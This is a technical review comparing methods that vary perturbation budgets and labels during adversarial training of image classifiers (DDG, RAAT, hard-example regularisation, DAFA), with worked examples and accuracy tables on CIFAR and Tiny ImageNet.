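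They repeated the experiment with 32 groups of four images. Lowering the budget of the least confident group to 4 raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, accuracy against PGD by 0.47 and accuracy against the Carlini and Wagner attack by 0.41. The change affected only about 3% of each batch. Larger budgets for confident groups made the network slightly more robust but sometimes lowered clean accuracy.

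Their method, Distribution-aware Dynamic Guidance (DDG), turns these findings into a rule. Let r be an image's rank in the batch, counted from the least confident:

budget = 8 + 2 × [ tanh(r − 8) − tanh(120 − r) ]

The function tanh is close to −1 for inputs below about −2 and close to +1 for inputs above about 2. The rule therefore has three levels. Roughly the eight least confident images have a budget of 4, the eight most confident have 12, and the rest have 8. (The paper describes the ranks as running from the most confident image down, which would reverse the budgets, but it also states that confident images should have the larger ones.)

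DDG changes the label too. It begins with ordinary label smoothing, which leaves a weight of γ on the old label and spreads the rest evenly over all L classes. If the network misclassifies the attacked image, the program adjusts this label:

new label = smoothed label + γ × (1 − batch accuracy) for the labelled class − 1/L for the most probable wrong class

Batch accuracy is the share of attacked images in the batch that the network classifies correctly. When it is low, the labelled class gets a larger bonus.

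### Three birds in one batch

Suppose a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images includes three photographs labelled "bird". For each one, "deer" is the most probable wrong class, and the other eight classes share the remaining probability equally.

| Photograph | Bird | Deer | Gap rule | Spread rule | Rank | DDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.92 | 0.02 | 13.5 | 13.7 | 125 | 12.0 |
| Barely right | 0.45 | 0.40 | 8.2 | 10.2 | 40 | 8.0 |
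| Wrong | 0.20 | 0.70 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 3 | 4.0 |

All three rules put the photographs in the same order, but only the gap rule and DDG give the misclassified one less than the standard budget. The DDG budget also depends on the rest of the batch. If nine more images were less certain than the third bird, its rank would be 12 and its budget 8 instead of 4, although its class-change distance would be the same.

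Now suppose γ is 0.8, batch accuracy is 50% and the network still classifies the third bird as a deer after the attack. The smoothed label gives "bird" 0.82 and every other class 0.02. DDG adds 0.40 to the weight of "bird", giving 1.22, and subtracts 0.10 from that of "deer", giving −0.08. The weights are no longer probabilities, and the negative weight makes training actively push the network away from "deer".

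The most probable wrong class always gets a negative weight, −γ/L. This is sensible if the photograph still shows a bird after the attack. If the attack has turned the bird into a deer, DDG penalizes the correct answer, "deer", more than ordinary adversarial training would. The smaller budget makes such a change less likely, but the label rule also applies to misclassified images with budgets of 8 or 12.

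### A gain against PGD that AutoAttack does not confirm

Zhao and colleagues compared DDG with other single-step methods on a ResNet-18. They used the framework of an earlier method, TDAT, for their experiments. FGSM-PGK was the most robust of the single-step methods against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TDAT | 82.46% | 55.41% | 48.06% |
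| | FGSM-PGK | 81.52% | 55.36% | 48.94% |
| | DDG | 82.67% | 59.33% | 48.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | TDAT | 57.32% | 33.06% | 26.61% |
| | DDG | 57.98% | 33.79% | 26.54% |
| Tiny ImageNet | TDAT | 42.51% | 23.56% | 16.64% |
| | DDG | 43.44% | 24.06% | 16.85% |

On CIFAR-10, DDG gained almost four points over TDAT against PGD but only 0.02 points against AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher on all three datasets. DDG is therefore useful for its small gain in clean accuracy at the same robustness, and its training takes about a tenth as much computation as ten-step methods.

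Removing DDG's adaptive budgets lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.67% to 81.70%, and accuracy against the Carlini and Wagner attack from 49.86% to 49.58%. Removing the label adjustment instead lowered clean accuracy further, to 80.38%, but raised accuracy against that attack to 50.87%. The adjusted labels evidently help against PGD but make the Carlini and Wagner attack easier. Zhao and colleagues suggest that sharper class boundaries make it harder to push an image towards just any wrong class, but easier to push it towards one particular class.

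### Changing the budget of boundary examples alone

DDG changes several things at once. Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their baseline was 100 epochs of standard adversarial training at a budget of 8, except that they trained on images the network misclassified without attacking them. They defined a boundary example as a correctly classified image that an attack within 0.8, a tenth of the normal budget, could make the network misclassify.

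They then reduced the budget for one group and kept it at 8 for the other:

| Group with the smaller budget | Budgets tested | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary examples | 0.8 and 0 | Almost unchanged | Improved with a suitable small budget |
| Other correctly classified images | 0.8 and 0 | Much lower | Not the main concern of the comparison |

Wang and colleagues plot these results over training. They conclude that full-strength attacks on boundary examples do little to make the network robust. In their view, such examples lack patterns that carry over to new images, so the network fits each one separately and its boundary becomes needlessly complicated.

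A simpler explanation for part of the contrast is that the two groups differ in size. In the same paper's main results, a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training had 82.92% clean accuracy and 51.81% accuracy against ten-step PGD at 8, a loss of 31 points. If that loss is spread roughly evenly over budgets from 0 to 8, attacks within 0.8 account for about 3 points, so about 3% of test images would count as boundary examples and about 80% would fall in the other group. The shares may differ among training images, but removing most of the attacks from the larger group would damage robustness whatever those images looked like.

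A fairer test would reduce the budget for an equally small random sample of the other images. If robust accuracy still barely changed, the small effect would not be specific to boundary examples. The effect on clean accuracy is harder to explain by the small number of examples alone, and it agrees with Zhao and colleagues' result that a smaller budget for about 3% of a batch raised clean accuracy by a percentage point.

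### From the experiment to a training method

Wang and colleagues built the smaller budget into Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT). The program attacks each image twice, once with a budget of 0.8 and once with a budget of 8. Training uses the result of the smaller attack if it fools the network, and the result of the larger attack otherwise. Under the paper's loss formula, most images that the network misclassifies without an attack also get the small budget, because the small attack usually leaves them misclassified. These images far outnumber the boundary examples in the experiment.

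The second part of RAAT addresses what the network does inside the ball. Wang and colleagues argue that a robust network should give the same final answer throughout the ball but should still register that the image is changing. Ideally, when an attacker has made a fraction μ of a perturbation, the network's internal features should have moved by the same fraction of their total change:

features(x + μΔ) − features(x) = μ × [ features(x + Δ) − features(x) ]

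Here Δ is the full perturbation, and the equation should hold at every layer. Such a network would be less likely to represent an attacked image of a bird the same way as the original. But it would still have to label both images as birds, even if people now saw a deer in the attacked one.

Training cannot enforce the equation directly, so RAAT uses a substitute. The method makes two randomly cropped and flipped versions of an image, attacks both and blends the results. It then penalises the network if its prediction for the blend differs from its predictions for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions.

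The table compares RAAT with standard adversarial training and with Cons-AT, an earlier method that trains a network to make consistent predictions when two versions of the same image are attacked. Each number is an average over three runs.

| Network and dataset | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| | Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% |
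| | RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| | Cons-AT | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| | RAAT | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Standard | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| | Cons-AT | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| | RAAT | 58.53% | 25.65% |

RAAT never did worse than standard training in this table, but Cons-AT achieved most of the same gain on the ResNet-18 without changing any budgets. The remaining difference on CIFAR-10 is 0.27 points of clean accuracy and 0.22 points of robust accuracy, about as much as results vary between runs. Wang and colleagues also tested the two parts of RAAT separately and found that each improved both accuracies.

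Adding the method to ReBAT, a stronger training procedure, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. This comparison used a PreActResNet-18, a variant of the ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 0.79 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.48.

### Hard examples and memorisation

If a network learns so little from full-strength attacks on difficult images, leaving those images out of training should do no harm. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified each one during training, and called those misclassified most often hard examples. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 at a budget of 8, leaving out either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images. They measured robust accuracy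 with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack that serves the same purpose as AutoAttack.

| Training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Hard examples raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.6. In a separate comparison, the harm depended on the budget. Leaving out the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy by 0.76 points when training and testing used a budget of 8 and by 0.68 at a budget of 4, but lowered it by 0.34 at a budget of 2. This suggests that hard images could be useful if they had smaller budgets than the rest, although Lee and colleagues did not test this.

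Their explanation is that adversarial training can fit hard examples only by memorising them. They prove a version of this for an invented task in which each input has a strong feature, many weak features and a "memory" feature. The table gives the average strength of each feature in the direction of the correct label.

| Feature | Normal example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | η | 0 |
| Each weak feature | βη | βη |
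| Memory | 0 | η in training, βη in testing |

The budget lies between βη and η, so an attacker can reverse the weak features but not the strong one, and adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak ones. The memory feature is strong on the training data but weak on new data. With m normal and n hard training examples, the classifier weights the strong and memory features in the ratio m to n.

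Lee and colleagues derive two theorems from this. As n grows, clean and robust accuracy on new normal examples both fall. On new hard examples, clean accuracy rises but robust accuracy falls. More hard examples therefore reduce robust accuracy on both kinds of input, while total clean accuracy may rise or fall.

In the printed formulas, n affects these accuracies only through a constant b that the classifier adds to its score. If b is zero, as the symmetry between the two classes would suggest, n has no effect on them. The formulas assume that the attacker leaves the memory feature of normal examples unchanged. If the attacker may alter that feature too, the predicted loss of robustness on normal examples appears even with b at zero. For example, with η at 2 and a budget of 1, robust accuracy on normal examples falls from 84% without hard examples in training to 77% with one hard example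 for every four normal ones.

The assumption that hard examples have no strong feature does most of the work. Several experiments support it in part:

- A network trained without the 5,000 hardest images had about 0% robust accuracy on them. A network trained with them reached up to 100%. Some of this contrast follows from choosing images that networks get wrong.
- Adversarial training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 19.92% clean accuracy on test images and 8.68% robust accuracy, which is below random guessing.
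- Ordinary training on the same 10,000 images gave 77.60% clean accuracy, almost the same as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest.

A network could hardly reach 77.60% if most of the 10,000 labels were wrong, so most of the unmodified hard images belong to their labeled classes. The problem must therefore arise when adversarial training perturbs them. This doesn't show that their true classes change, because a perturbation can make an image unlearnable for a network while still being much too small for people to see another class in it.

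Real images do not divide neatly into normal and hard. Removing more than about 20% of the hardest images made robustness decline again, and the best cut-off depended on the budget. Lee and colleagues therefore keep all the images and soften their labels in proportion to difficulty. If s is an image's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ is the weight chosen for the hardest image, the labelled class gets a weight of

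1 − (1 − λ) × s

and the other classes share the rest. On CIFAR-10, this left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13% and raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03%. Softening every label by the same average amount reached only 51.99%.

### Larger budgets for harder classes

Two years earlier, the same four researchers and two colleagues had recommended a larger budget where the network is weakest (*DAFA*; Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024). *DAFA* addresses how unevenly adversarial training protects different classes. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES had an average robust accuracy of 49.80% on CIFAR-10, but only 21.31% on its worst class.

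Cats are especially difficult to classify. Networks mostly misclassify them as similar animals, such as dogs, and seldom as vehicles. When Lee and colleagues trained a network to tell cats from four other kinds of animal, cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes, but they had the highest when the other four classes were not animals.

Their theorem describes two bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions. The harder class has a mean of η in every dimension and a standard deviation σ greater than 1. The other class has a mean of −αη and a standard deviation of 1, so a larger α moves it farther away. With a budget of epsilon in each dimension, define

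g = (1 + α)η/2 − epsilon

A = 2σ√d / (σ² − 1)

For the classifier with the lowest total robust error, the error on the harder class is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below

−A·g + √( (A·g/σ)² + 2 ln σ / (σ² − 1) )

This error falls as α grows, and so does the difference between the two classes' errors. For example, when d is 4, σ is 2, η is 1 and the budget is 0.5, the harder class has a robust error of 35% and the easier one 11% at α = 1. At α = 2, the errors are 12% and 5%. A class is therefore harder to protect when another class is close by.

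Distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA) responds by moving the model boundary away from the harder class and towards its neighbours. After 70 epochs of ordinary training, the program calculates pᵢ(j), the average probability that the network gives class j on attacked images of class i. It then compares every pair of classes. If class i is harder than class j, meaning that pᵢ(i) is below pⱼ(j), it transfers some weight from j to i:

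transfer = λ × pᵢ(j) × pⱼ(j)

Every class starts with a weight of 1. The final weight multiplies both the class's budget and its share of the loss on unmodified images. The table shows this calculation for three classes, with invented probabilities and λ set to 1.

| Class | Own probability | Transfers | Weight | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.35 | +0.1125 from dog, +0.015 from truck | 1.1275 | 9.0 |
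| Dog | 0.45 | −0.1125 to cat, +0.0075 from truck | 0.895 | 7.2 |
| Truck | 0.75 | −0.015 to cat, −0.0075 to dog | 0.9775 | 7.8 |

The example assumes that the network gives attacked cat images a probability of 0.25 for "dog" and 0.02 for "truck", and attacked dog images a probability of 0.01 for "truck". Most of the extra budget for cats comes from dogs, even though trucks are the easiest class. The weights still add up to 3, so the average budget is unchanged if each class has the same number of images.

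DAFA greatly improved the worst class on CIFAR-10 at a small cost to the average. Robust accuracy is again against Adaptive Auto Attack:

| Training | Average clean | Worst-class clean | Average robust | Worst-class robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.04% | 65.70% | 49.80% | 21.31% |
| TRADES with DAFA | 81.63% | 67.90% | 49.05% | 30.53% |

Most of the improvement came from the loss weights. The weights alone raised worst-class robust accuracy to 28.10%, while the class budgets alone raised it to 23.64%. The budgets still had an effect in a simpler test on birds and cats, where the class with the larger training budget had higher clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, DAFA raised worst-class robust accuracy only from 1.33% to 2.33%.

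### Why the recommendations differ

DAFA is meant to move the boundary between two classes, while the image-level rules are meant to reduce the conflict over where it lies. Suppose a cat and a dog are 12 steps apart on a line. With budgets of 8, their perturbation balls overlap across the middle 4 steps, and the centre of the overlap is halfway between the images. Budgets of 9 for the cat and 7 for the dog move that centre one step closer to the dog. Cats gain protection, dogs lose some, and the average may hardly change. Budgets of 4 for both would remove the conflict and make the unmodified images easier to classify, but would give the cat less protection.

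CIFAR-10 images are much farther apart than this in pixel distance, so the balls don't actually overlap. The example describes competition over a network's limited ability to separate classes.

The right choice depends on which errors matter. DAFA protects the worst class but slightly lowers average accuracy. DDG and RAAT reduce the budget of images that are hard to protect, mainly to preserve average clean accuracy without losing average robustness. Such images are probably more common in hard classes, so these methods could lower accuracy on the worst class. Zhao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Fakorede and colleagues do not report accuracy by class.

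DAFA also sets one budget per class, so it gives the same budget to a clear photograph of a cat and a blurry one, while the image-level rules would distinguish them. A program could use both, with a larger average budget for cats and a smaller one for the cats that the network classifies most weakly.

### Attacked images without new labels

None of these five studies reports asking people whether the perturbed images had changed their true class. The budgets depend on a network's probabilities, ranks, past mistakes or confusion between classes. Like a successful attack in IAAT, these measures describe the model's boundary rather than the true one.

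The large budgets need checking as much as the small ones. For images that the network classifies confidently, the gap rule allows budgets up to about 14, and DDG allows 12. Even at a budget of 8, people saw a different class in some CIFAR-10 images, and a network can be confident about a low-contrast photograph whose true class would change under a perturbation of 12.

The missing labels could reverse DAFA's recommendation. Cats and dogs resemble each other to people as well as to networks, so attacks may turn cats into dogs at smaller distances than they turn trucks into anything else. If so, raising the budget for cats would add wrong labels to the class that already has the most. People could settle this by labelling equal numbers of attacked images of cats, dogs and trucks at budgets of 7, 8 and 9.
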